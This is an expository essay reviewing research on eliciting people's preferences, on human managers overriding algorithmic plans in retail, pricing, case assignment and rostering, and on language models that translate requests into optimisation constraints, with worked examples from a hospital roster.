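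A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed 404 people over three to five sessions. They departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, how consistent their answers were and how consistent the models fitted to each session were. With one modelling method, a model trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people in the less consistent half on both measures than for those in the more consistent half on both. Predictions for the less consistent people also usually got worse as they answered more questions after training.

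Some of this error is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would not repeat. (A split at the median also puts about half of any group on the "unstable" side, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.)

Some of the changes in people's answers may have been improvements. People with consistent answers tended to rely increasingly on the one feature they cared about most. They may have been settling their views, or they may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut. The software should give more weight to a person's latest answers if their views are settling, but trust the earlier ones if they are tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which is happening.

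The participants in both studies were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the studies lasted days or weeks. Ben has worked night shifts and knows how they affect him, so his answers may well be more stable. But his circumstances may also change more over a year than any participant's views about kidneys did over two weeks.

### Ranking 72 school programmes

From 2011, San Francisco's school assignment system, a separate project from its new start times, let families rank as many schools as they liked. An algorithm then filled the places using these rankings and a set of priorities. It was strategy-proof, meaning that a family couldn't get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The designers assumed that families already had preferences over all the schools and would report them truthfully.

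For *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. Parents could choose from 72 elementary programmes, and one compared the school tours to a full-time job. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the assignment algorithm. One had heard from some parents that she should list as many schools as possible, and from others that listing only two would improve her chances.

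Advice to list only two schools is bad under this algorithm, because leaving out acceptable schools can't help. Under a strategy-proof rule, people gain nothing by answering falsely, but they answer honestly only if they know and believe this.

Children from neighbourhoods with the lowest test scores had priority, and their families ranked 5.5 schools on average, compared with 11.6 for other families. Robertson and colleagues suggest that better-off families may have been more strategic, but list length is weak evidence for this because a long list can be honest. Families with priority had less reason to add schools, since 96% of them got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. They may also have had less time to research schools, as the researchers acknowledge.

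A ranking also leaves out the reasons behind it. One parent, who had a child with special needs and no car, objected to a school three blocks uphill. If she leaves it off her list, the algorithm has no record that a bus might have changed her mind. The city's school board voted in December 2018 to replace the system, after finding that segregation had increased and many parents were dissatisfied.

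The interviews included few low-income families, so they probably understate the difficulties. The parents interviewed seem to have known a good deal about what they wanted, such as a school they could reach, but they had trouble turning that into a ranking of programmes they had never seen. This doesn't fully support either claim. Software that asked about distance and language programmes, then searched for suitable schools, might have spared them much of the work.

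### When people want different things

Even if everyone's preferences are perfectly settled, a team still has to combine them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen must all work the same monthly pattern. They care about the number of nights and the number of days when their shifts change at short notice. Each divides a weight of 1 between the two. Ana puts 0.9 on nights, Ben 0.7 and Chen 0.2, with the rest on changes. Lower scores are better:

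| Pattern | Nights | Changes | Ana | Ben | Chen | Score with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few nights | 2 | 8 | **2.6** | **3.8** | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4.0** |
| Few changes | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 6.2 | **3.2** | 5.6 |

The average weight on nights is 0.6, so the software picks the balanced pattern, although nobody ranks it first. This may be a reasonable compromise, since all three rank it second. Averaging scores of this kind also never picks a plan when another is better for everybody. But the balanced pattern would lose a vote against the one with few nights by two to one. The manager needs to know that before she announces the result as what the team wants.

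Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Ben claims a weight of 1 on nights, the average rises to 0.7 and the pattern with few nights wins, with a score of 3.8. If Chen then claims a weight of 0, the average falls to about 0.63 and the balanced pattern wins again, but two of the answers are now false, and the manager couldn't learn much from them about next month.

Not replying to the survey can do as much damage. If Chen never replies and the others answer honestly, the average is 0.8, the pattern with few nights wins, and Chen's score goes from 4 to 6.8. In Boston's consultation on school start times, schools with more disadvantaged pupils had fewer replies.

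Combining many people's answers evens out some individual changes of mind, but close results remain doubtful. On one of the harder choices between two kidney patients, the answers split 53% to 47%, among people who departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues warn that combining answers can also drown out minorities.

Groups can have some goals that don't appear in any member's individual wishes. *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, by Robertson, Nguyen and colleagues, draws on 27 interviews with parents and people who helped them apply in two neighbouring school districts. Both districts asked families what they wanted for their own children, but the districts also wanted integrated schools, and adding up the families' answers was a poor way to achieve that. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which people who divided up tasks or goods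 by algorithm wanted to talk and find a compromise themselves. These findings support steering, at least for small teams, though discussion can give more influence to whoever talks most.

### What to do about unreliable answers

One reply from supporters of asking first is to use models that expect mistakes, such as the Bayesian methods described earlier. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated people, comparing carefully chosen questions with random ones. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when mistakes were most likely on close calls. It also recovered well when people changed their preferences, if the options had few features. When the options had many features and the change was drastic, the carefully chosen questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse, because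 they were based on answers that no longer applied.

The advantage also disappeared when the model's form was badly wrong, for example when the model was a weighted sum but the person followed a series of rules. If Ben doesn't mind three nights a month but hates a fourth, a single weight on nights will misrepresent his preferences however many questions he answers.

Repeating some questions takes little effort, and Boerstler and colleagues recommend it when the stakes are high and the questions are hard. With six repeated pairs among 60, they could identify people whose answers were inconsistent. The gambling results suggest that some repeats should also take a different form, such as asking people to choose between two rosters after they have given a set of scores.

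Planners can also offer a menu of finished plans, so that nobody has to state a weight. The evidence for this is thin, because San Francisco's officials chose school start times from such a menu but no similar group chose without one. The city's school rankings suggest that any such menu should be short.

Asking for reasons has better support, though from a small study. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people who explained their kidney allocation decisions. Ten of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum would miss. Six expressed uncertainty, and some of those six said more information about the patients might change their decision. A list of their choices would not have shown any of this. But four people changed their opinions during the conversation, so asking for reasons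 also helps form preferences. A supporter of steering would welcome that, but somebody who wants to record Ben's existing views may regard it as interference.

### An experiment that could settle it

A hospital could test the two claims. Staff on half the wards, chosen at random, would answer questions and then receive the best roster for their answers. Staff on the other wards would start from a draft and change the goals or constraints after each new version. Both groups would use the same solver, and they would swap methods after six months so that everyone tried both. Staff would rate each roster after working it for several months, because a first-day rating might only show whether they had enjoyed the process.

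Everyone would have to list limits such as childcare before starting. Otherwise, steering could lead to better results just because it reveals missing facts. People may also like a roster because they helped to make it, so the hospital would need some wards where a few colleagues steer on behalf of the rest. If the colleagues who didn't take part are equally satisfied, the reason is probably the roster itself.

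If people know what they want before they see a plan, the two methods should produce similar satisfaction, and the hospital could choose whichever took less time. If people find out what they want by looking at plans, steering should produce higher satisfaction, especially among new staff who have never worked the shifts. None of the experiments on bets, kidneys or schools compared the two methods. Tests that use simulated conversations with planning software can't provide this comparison either, because simulated nurses don't work the shifts they are assigned.

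## Should people be able to override the plan?

However the hospital collects its information, the manager will eventually get a roster that looks wrong to her. Some researchers want her to be able to override it, that is, to depart from what the software recommended, because she knows things the model leaves out, such as Ben's childcare. Others expect her to make the roster worse, because people who correct software are often biased and inconsistent.

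She can also spot a real problem but miss the best way to fix it. Suppose the solver's roster has a total of 7 points and puts Ben on nights, but she knows he has no childcare. If she swaps him with Ana, the total rises to 13. The best roster that keeps him off nights puts Chen there instead, for a total of 10.

Some overrides involve no special knowledge. A manager who hears every complaint but never sees the total may give the night shift to whoever complains least. So it matters what people knew when they overrode the software and what their employer rewarded.

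### Merchants who kept old car parts

An American retailer of car parts built a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores. Merchants, the employees who decide what the stores stock, could keep a flagged product, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that they overrode 71.24% of the recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested how these overrides affected profit. The retailer carried out the overrides in some stores and ignored them in randomly selected others.

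The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). On average, overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised it by more than 23% for products in their growth stage, which were new to the market, but reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. The average loss was only borderline significant in most of the researchers' robustness checks, so it is less certain than the difference between new and older products, which was clear in all of them.

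The tool's forecasts relied heavily on past sales, and a new part has none. Merchants could also learn about demand from manufacturers, whom they talked to all the time. Manufacturers learn early which parts are in demand because the owner of a car under warranty usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The researchers learned of the merchants' conversations with manufacturers through interviews, so the trial doesn't show how many of the good overrides resulted from those conversations. It also doesn't show why merchants kept so many older products, for which the tool had plenty of data.

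### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

In that trial, merchants could only accept or reject the tool's final decision. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested letting merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast, which an algorithm then used to decide what to stock. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with full automation. Similarly, the hospital manager could enter Ben's childcare as a constraint instead of swapping shifts herself.

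These results suggest that people should correct the inputs and leave the decision to the software, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of override. Neither trial randomly assigned merchants to one kind or the other. The trials also differed in coverage, since the first included only products that the tool recommended removing, while the second also included products that stores might add.

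The second trial is also useful because the researchers measured whether the merchants' changes contained information. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and η the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the corrected forecast's error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The second term is always positive unless the merchant makes the same change every time, so random changes make the forecast worse. The last term is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The variance falls only if

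cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

A merchant can therefore know something useful and still make the forecast less accurate if her changes also contain enough noise. In the trial, the changes added 2,361 to the variance, but their correlation with the algorithm's errors removed 4,130, a net reduction of 1,768. The merchants must have known something that the algorithm's forecasts didn't reflect. This wasn't necessarily private information, since they may have noticed a repeated mistake that a better algorithm would have avoided.

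The gains were very uneven. Kesavan and colleagues compared the average squared forecast error, adjusted for the number of stores, between products that the merchants could adjust and products left to the algorithm:

| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stage | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |

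The increase for low-margin products could be due to chance, but the reductions for growth-stage and high-margin products probably aren't. The researchers use margin as a measure of motivation, presumably because merchants have more reason to take care over products that earn more. Among established products, merchants changed 82% of the high-margin forecasts and 79% of the low-margin ones, so they evidently didn't save their changes for the products where those changes would help.

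### Price cuts at Zalando

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country every week. Category managers, who each follow one part of the range, can replace it with a larger discount. They may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data, but they have to choose the same discount for every country. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two experiments in which the company blocked some of these changes (*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, 2024).

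The first covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers ranked the managers' changes by how their predicted profit margins compared with those of the algorithm's prices. They used only the bottom half, and blocked a random selection of those. The managers didn't know about the experiment. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and the company blocked every change in the treatment group, whatever its rank. These are the effects of blocking on products whose prices managers had tried to change:

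| Changes blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, bottom half only | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13% |
| Second experiment, bottom half | +15% | −27% | −21% | +10.5% |
| Second experiment, top half | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

(The paper gives the first price rise as 30%, but the logarithmic change it reports, 0.305, is equivalent to 36%.)

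The first experiment included only the price changes most likely to fail, so it couldn't show what Zalando's managers contribute with the rest. On its own, it would suggest that Zalando should stop them from changing prices. In the second experiment, blocking all their changes had no statistically clear effect on profit, and blocking the better half reduced profit by about a third.

Even for the bottom half, the evidence is weaker than the 237% figure makes it look. Without blocking, part of this group would have made a profit and part a loss, so the baseline total was small and any change looks large as a percentage. When the second experiment blocked the same kind of change, the 10.5% gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both experiments were also short. Managers sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock, and the cost of keeping that stock might not appear within two weeks.

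Huelden and colleagues suspect that the managers' bad changes came from overconfidence and from using a single price for all countries. Using a single price reflects the limits of the job as much as bias, since nobody could set thousands of prices for each country by hand. The researchers attribute the good changes to the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change per week, which managers could exceed when they saw that a product needed a larger cut.

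### Who gets the difficult case

At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, managers had always assigned cases to legal analysts. The analysts prepare cases against companies, and a case expires if it takes too long. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Managers assigned cases to 39 randomly selected analysts, and an algorithm assigned them to the other 56.

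The algorithm reduced the share of cases completed by year-end by 5 percentage points, from about 40%, although the researchers had predicted it would help. They found no clear difference in fines or appeals, so the managers' analysts don't seem to have worked faster by being careless. The result is fairly fragile. The standard error is 2.6 points, and a test that reshuffled the analysts between groups gave a 7% probability of an effect at least this large arising by chance.

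The managers were matching complex cases to experienced analysts. When managers assigned the work, cases given to experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those given to less experienced analysts. Under the algorithm, the gap was 3 points. Nearly all the lost completions were among complex cases, although that difference is only weakly significant.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute this to managers' knowledge of things that are hard to record, such as how well an analyst writes or copes with pressure. That may be part of the reason, but the agency had records of its analysts' experience. The algorithm shuffled the cases at random, divided them evenly between analysts in the same sector, and then selected and scheduled what each could finish. It repeated this 100 times and kept the version with the most cases due to finish by the end of the year. It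 didn't match difficult cases to experienced analysts, and 34 of the analysts hadn't been hired when it ran. A modeller could have added a penalty for giving a complex case to a beginner. The experiment shows that these managers did better than this algorithm, but a better model might have closed some of the gap.

It also didn't test overrides, because the managers never saw the algorithm's list for their own analysts. The closest thing to advice was a suggested completion date, which the agency showed on randomly selected cases. The dates raised on-time completion by about 4 points overall, with most of the gain among cases that managers had assigned.

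### When people want something else

In Peru, the managers and the algorithm both aimed to finish as many cases as possible before they expired. Elsewhere, people may override software because they care about something its objective leaves out. Alibaba's packing workers sometimes chose a larger box because it was easier to fill. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe doctors who reordered their tasks to group similar ones, which saved mental effort but could reduce their productivity in the long run. They also cite pricing research in which managers seemed to respond more to stock and sales, which were easy to see, than to revenue.

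Zalando's results may have a similar explanation. Its category managers' price cuts greatly increased sales and revenue but had no clear effect on profit. The managers are supposed to maximise profit, but the researchers acknowledge that other goals may influence them. If a manager worries most about unsold stock, many of those cuts did what she wanted.

Such an override can look like bias when the person's goal differs from the model's objective, and sometimes the person's goal is better. If the hospital's model doesn't account for how tired people get, a manager who accepts a higher total to give Chen a rest is correcting the objective. She isn't correcting it if she gives a friend the early shift. None of the experiments varied what people were rewarded for, so they can't show how many bad overrides would disappear if the rewards matched the model's objective.

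### Control, trust and fairness

Overrides that add no information might still be worth allowing if they persuade people to use the software. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and often avoid the algorithm even when they have seen it do better than the human. But people don't dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, although the experts they studied were especially inclined to trust their own.

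In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) looked for a way to make people more willing to use algorithms. In three studies, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between making their own and using those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants who could modify the algorithm's forecasts were considerably more likely to choose it, and they performed better as a result. This held even when the changes they could make were severely restricted.

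The improvement came from using the algorithm more, so it isn't evidence that the participants' changes made its forecasts more accurate. Letting the manager make one swap may be worthwhile if she would otherwise discard the roster and write her own. At Zalando, the algorithm's prices apply by default, so an override doesn't have this benefit.

The people who receive the plan may prefer that nobody can change it. Bai, Dai and colleagues ran a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse where workers collect products from lists (*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, 2022). A random half of the workers got their lists from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the rest got theirs from a person who followed the same rule. Workers who used the machine rated their assignments as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, a large difference,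 and picked products 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently. The effects lasted beyond the first day, and the main results held in a second experiment with different workers.

Chen may therefore accept a night shift from the software but suspect favouritism if the manager moves him there by hand. The warehouse experiment didn't include overrides, so this is only a plausible extension of its findings. The benefit may also be smaller when the work is less uniform. In Peru, the algorithm gave analysts more equal workloads, but it did no better in teams where workloads had been more uneven.

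### Four rules for overrides

An organisation doesn't have to choose between allowing every override and forbidding them all:

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Free override | Field trials: lower profit on car parts, no clear effect on profit at Zalando |
| Limited adjustment | Laboratory: people use the algorithm more and forecast better |
| Override with a stated reason | None of these experiments tested it |
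| Override only where the model lacks data | Suggested by the results for new car parts, but not tested as a rule |

The best argument for letting people override the plan freely is that software sometimes makes absurd mistakes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention automatic pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who saw those prices could have corrected them without special knowledge.

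Some evidence from forecasting supports limiting the size of a change. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they restricted adjustments. But *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) found that planners usually improved a forecast when they lowered it, particularly when the change was large. A limit would have prevented the most useful corrections. A limit could also block a necessary change to the roster. If the manager may raise the total by no more than 3 points, she can swap Ben with Chen. But if Chen can't work nights either, the only roster left has a total of 13, which the limit forbids.

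If a manager states the reason for a change, the modeller can turn that reason into a constraint, so the manager won't have to make the same correction to next week's roster. But people can write a convincing reason for a biased change, and a busy manager may skip a good change to avoid filling in the form. The software would still need to check every change against the hard constraints, whatever the reason.

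Allowing overrides only where data are missing would have worked well for the merchants who vetoed removals. But in the later trial, only 521 of 17,476 products were in their growth stage, and merchants' changes also raised profit on established products with high margins. The rule also assumes that someone can tell where data are missing. The hospital might have years of records of Ben's shifts but no field for childcare.

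Zalando tested a fifth rule, which blocks the overrides that are forecast to do worst. This is promising because managers can still make good changes. But the forecast uses the same data as the algorithm's price, so the rule may also block a change by a manager who has noticed something new.

### Separating information from bias

People rarely find out whether their overrides were right. A manager who never gives Ben a night shift won't learn whether he would have turned up. Research that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite shows that even a rational person can keep overruling a machine indefinitely when their own decisions determine what evidence they see. To find out whether overrides help, the hospital would have to ignore some of them at random, as the car-parts retailer and Zalando did.

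It should always act on limits such as childcare, and on anything that affects safety. For other changes, the manager would write down the fact behind her override, and the hospital would randomly choose one of three responses:

1. keep the solver's roster;
2. make the manager's change;
3. enter her fact in the model and solve again.

If the third response gives better results than the first, her fact was useful. If it also does better than the second, she should supply facts and let the solver make the changes. If only the second does well, she probably knows something that she can't put into words or that the model can't represent.

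To detect bias, the hospital could ask a manager from another hospital to correct the same rosters using only the data in the model. She doesn't know the staff, so her changes can't reflect private information about them. If both managers favour senior nurses to the same extent, the cause is probably a shared habit. The hospital could also reward half of its own managers for the outcomes that the model is meant to improve. If their overrides become more useful, the earlier problem was at least partly that their goals had differed from the model's.

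The hospital would have to judge the results by uncovered shifts and by how staff rate the rosters after working them. It couldn't use the model's total, because the solver has already found the lowest possible total, so no override could improve on it.

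## Can a language model turn a request into the right constraints?

To enter Ben's childcare as a fact instead of swapping shifts by hand, the manager needs someone to write it as a constraint. Few hospital managers can do this, and a modeller may take days to reply. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write a constraint from an ordinary sentence in seconds. It can also write the wrong constraint, and the solver will then return a plan that is provably optimal for the wrong problem.

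### From a sentence to a roster

Systems of this kind usually divide the work into three steps:

1. A language model translates the request into a constraint, an objective, or a change to an existing one.
2. An ordinary solver searches for the best feasible plan.
3. A language model describes the result in plain words, and the person replies with the next request.

A solver can be useful even if a language model plans well. In the tests described below, GPT-5 often found very good school timetables by trial and error. But a solver can also prove that its plan is the best one for the mathematical model it was given. If the first step mistranslated the request into that model, the plan may not be the best one for what the user asked.

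Suppose the manager types: "Ben can work the night shift only if Ana works the early shift, because she looks after his child that evening." The correct constraint is

x(Ben, night) ≤ x(Ana, early)

If Ben works nights, the left side is 1, so the right side must be 1 too. If he doesn't, the left side is 0 and Ana can work any shift. Now suppose the language model writes the two sides the wrong way round:

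x(Ana, early) ≤ x(Ben, night)

This means that whenever Ana works early, Ben has to work nights. It is an easy mistake to make, because people also confuse "if" with "only if". Each version removes one of the six possible rosters:

| Constraint | Roster it removes | Best remaining roster | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Ana late, Ben night, Chen early | Ana early, Ben night, Chen late | 9 |
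| Reversed | Ana early, Ben late, Chen night | Ana late, Ben night, Chen early | 7 |

The solver cannot detect the mistake because both constraints are valid, and the wrong roster has the better total. In the third step, the language model can tell the manager that this is the best roster that respects the rule about Ben and Ana, which is true of the rule the solver was given. The manager may not discover the mistake until Ben has nobody to look after his child.

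### Why translation is hard to measure

In automatic formulation, a language model translates an ordinary-language description of a problem into an optimisation model. Researchers have held a competition and built several benchmarks for this task, and companies such as Microsoft and the solver maker Gurobi have released tools for it. According to *Let's Have a Conversation*, these methods can work well for people who describe their problem in almost mathematical terms. In one of its examples, a school principal asks for two objectives, weights one twice as heavily as the other, and rules out a 7:50 start for one school. Most principals would be more likely to say that mornings are hard for their families.

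The CHAT-Opt project, which began two years before ChatGPT, has worked on automatic formulation for years. As the project neared its end in May 2026, Guns wrote that the biggest challenge had been collecting suitable problem descriptions and defining how to evaluate the constraint models that language models write. His team was on its third attempt, and he didn't think any single laboratory could get it right. He invited others to contribute to DCP-Bench-Open, an open collection of problems with its own evaluation software, and to help keep the descriptions realistic and unambiguous.

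Those two aims conflict to some extent. An ambiguous description has no single correct translation to grade against. But real requests are often ambiguous, and a benchmark that removes the ambiguity tests an easier task than the one the manager needs done.

Marking a translation is difficult even when the description is clear, because two correct models may use different variables. A simple method is to solve the two models being compared and check whether their best scores match, but a wrong model can have the same best score as a correct one. For example, on the day when the rest rule keeps Chen off the early shift, both versions of the constraint about Ben and Ana lead to the same roster, with a total of 9. A benchmark that used only that day would mark the reversed constraint as correct.

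*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers questions about an existing optimisation model. The team tested it on 24 optimisation models, with 172 questions that experts had written and answered. They checked by hand for wrong constraints that still gave a matching score, because they had seen rare cases of this. The best of the four language models, OpenAI's o3, got 88.9% right overall.

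"Why not" questions are the closest to a new request, because the language model has to write a constraint. If somebody asks why the plan doesn't use a certain supplier, the software adds a constraint requiring that supplier, solves the problem again and compares the costs. On these questions, o3 got 78.4% right and the older GPT-4.1 got 62.2%.

The errors of o3 were also harder to spot. About 65% were logic errors, such as valid code that didn't match what the user meant, compared with 22% for GPT-4.1. Logic errors occurred in about 7% of all questions for o3 and 3% for GPT-4.1, but that is only about a dozen questions and half a dozen, so the difference could be chance. Still, it makes sense that a model which rarely writes code that crashes will have a larger share of mistakes that nobody notices. The explanations caused less trouble, and Chen and colleagues saw no invented claims in them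 when the software had chosen the right function and settings.

### Ten schools and 436 simulated stakeholders

In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Joshua Drossman, Alexandre Jacquillat and Sébastien Martin tested whether a conversation can correct a bad translation, which one-off questions don't show. They used a small version of San Francisco's school scheduling problem, which Martin had worked on for the city. Each of 10 schools gets one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules.

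The people in these conversations were also language models. Each played a parent, principal, administrator or transport coordinator with a private score for every schedule:

U = w₁ × (own school's time) + w₂ × (load within limit) + w₃ × (change within limit)

The weights add up to 1. The first part is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the school's start time. The second is 1 if the largest number of pupils starting at once is below the stakeholder's limit, and 0 if not. The third applies the same kind of test to the average change from current start times. Stakeholders didn't reveal these numbers, but made remarks such as "Drop-off before 8 is tough for our family."

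The researchers wrote 109 such scoring rules. They combined each with a vague or a precise way of speaking and with brief or detailed feedback on proposed schedules, which gave 436 stakeholders. Each talked to eight versions of the optimisation software, for a total of 3,488 conversations. These are the results for the best of four designs, using GPT-4.1:

| | Found the stakeholder's best schedule | Average share of highest possible score |
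|---|---|---|
| Starting schedule | 8.3% | 56% |
| One exchange | 16.7% | 70% |
| One exchange, with the stakeholder told to share everything | 26.3% | 75% |
| Full conversation | 65.1% | 93% |

The researchers attribute the improvement to what the software learns about preferences during the conversation, but some of it may come from having more attempts. Each stakeholder could use a tool that reported whether a schedule was their best, and the researchers counted the best schedule that came up at any point. The software ran the solver about six times per conversation. Six independent attempts with a 16.7% chance each would succeed at least once about 67% of the time. Repetition alone would probably achieve less, because some stakeholders are hard to satisfy on every attempt. A fairer comparison would have the software propose six schedules without receiving any replies.

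### Four designs and a missing school

The four designs differed in how much help the language model had:

| Design | Found the best schedule | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| Code, with a description of the problem and a basic model | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| The same, with the solver's output turned into a readable schedule | 54.8% | 6.1 |
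| Four fixed tools instead of code | 65.1% | 6.5 |

Each design prevented a different kind of failure. The general chatbot often tried schedules one by one, which is unworkable for a real district with more than a hundred schools. The second design sometimes misread the solver's raw output and presented a schedule that the solver had not produced.

The third design could still make modelling errors that the stakeholder had no way of noticing. In one conversation, the simulated principal of Everett Middle School asked for a later start and for pupils to be spread more evenly over the day. The software offered to show what would happen if some schools had no start time, and the principal agreed. It then changed the constraint for another school, McCoppin, from exactly one start time to at most one. A school with no start time adds no pupils to the load, and the new code also left it out of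 the average change, so leaving McCoppin closed could improve both measures. The code also used another school's number for Everett. The researchers describe formulation errors of this kind as a consistent pattern in the designs that wrote code.

The fourth design couldn't make this error. Its tools could fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weight of either objective, set a limit on either objective, or remove an earlier change. When the same principal asked for a 9:30 start and less disruption, the software found that the average change couldn't go below 16 minutes. It reported this and suggested what to relax.

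However, the simulated stakeholders cared only about their own school's time, a limit on the load and a limit on the average change, and the software had a tool for each. No stakeholder wanted, for example, two schools to start at the same time, whatever that time was, so that a parent could drop off both children. None of the four tools can express that directly, and free-form code might handle such requests better.

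The tools' advantage also shrank with a newer language model. With GPT-4.1, the tool-based design found the best schedule in 65.1% of conversations, compared with 31.4% for the general chatbot. With GPT-5, the figures were 63.3% and 44.7%. The researchers had written the instructions and tools for GPT-4.1, so a version written for GPT-5 might have widened the gap again. Models released since then may need less help, or a different kind.

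### Can language models stand in for people?

Whether the 65% would hold with real parents depends on how well a language model can imitate a parent. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave 11 language models the instructions from nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. Qwen-72B, one of the most successful models, reproduced the main findings of seven experiments, while the much smaller Qwen-7B reproduced three.

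The models matched the direction of an effect better than they matched how much people's answers varied. They also tended to be more rational than people. In one forecasting task, the right response to random changes in demand was to ignore them, which would score 0. People averaged 0.59, Qwen-72B scored 0.40, and GPT-4 scored 0.16.

Experiments in which several participants interacted were harder for the models to reproduce. In one, people had to judge a product from the length of the queue for it. Some models reproduced the finding that people take a long queue as a sign of a good product, and others reproduced the finding that people take a short queue as a sign of a bad one, but none reproduced both.

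This makes the ranking of the four school-scheduling designs more credible than the exact success rates. The evidence is only indirect, because Zhang and colleagues tested decisions in games, not conversations about a timetable, and used older models. However, their simulations were weakest for interactions, which include conversations between two language models. Real parents may also give up after three messages or forget to mention what matters most to them, whereas the simulated parents had access to their weights and limits throughout.

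### Twelve people plan a trip

Two studies have tested parts of this approach on people. Kuroki and colleagues asked 12 people to plan a day on foot in each of three cities they had never visited, starting and finishing at a central station. They had 20 minutes to plan each day. For one city they used LAPPI, for another a version with two language models, and for the third Google Maps with a spreadsheet and, if they wanted, Google Search and ChatGPT.

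With LAPPI, a person describes their interests and GPT-4 suggests sights. After the person chooses some, GPT-4 scores each from 0 to 10 and estimates how long a visit will take. Google Maps supplies the walking times, and a solver finds a route with a high total score within the person's time limit.

On average, people rated LAPPI as more efficient and easier to use than the ordinary tools. They also felt that its suggestions suited them better, had more confidence in the final plan and found the route more sensible. But their ratings did not differ significantly on how much they enjoyed planning, whether the time at each sight was appropriate, or whether the final plan reflected their preferences. A second language model made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

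These results are slightly worrying because people became more confident in their plans without clearly feeling that the plans suited them better. But the study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

All 24 routes from LAPPI were within the time limit, compared with eight of the 12 that people planned with ordinary tools. But unless the person specified how long a visit would take, LAPPI relied on GPT-4's estimate. If GPT-4 allows one hour for a museum that takes three, the solver will accept a ten-hour plan that would actually take twelve. This is another translation error that the solver can't detect, in a number instead of a rule.

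LAPPI's designers also fixed the types of constraint in advance. If someone asks for an early lunch, the system can't add the time window this requires, because that is a new type of constraint. Kuroki and colleagues suggest letting the language model write such constraints. That would make the system more flexible but also allow errors like the one that left out McCoppin.

### 131 people plan an afternoon

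The second study, by Fouilhé and colleagues, tested the explanations. Participants planned a family's afternoon by choosing from 19 goals, which had 224 minimal conflicts between them. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the highest-scoring set of compatible goals they could, with a bonus for high scores. The software could identify which goals conflicted but had no access to the points.

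The researchers randomly divided 131 people into two groups. One group chose questions from a fixed list and received answers from templates. The other group could type questions freely or pick from suggestions, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, interpreted their questions and explained the answers.

| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average points, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
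| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The language model made no significant difference to people's scores, but the scores varied so much that the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of nearly two. People in the language-model group asked half as many questions, but a single question such as "Can I add any other goals?" could lead to many queries. They also gave significantly higher ratings on the two questions about how helpful the explanations were.

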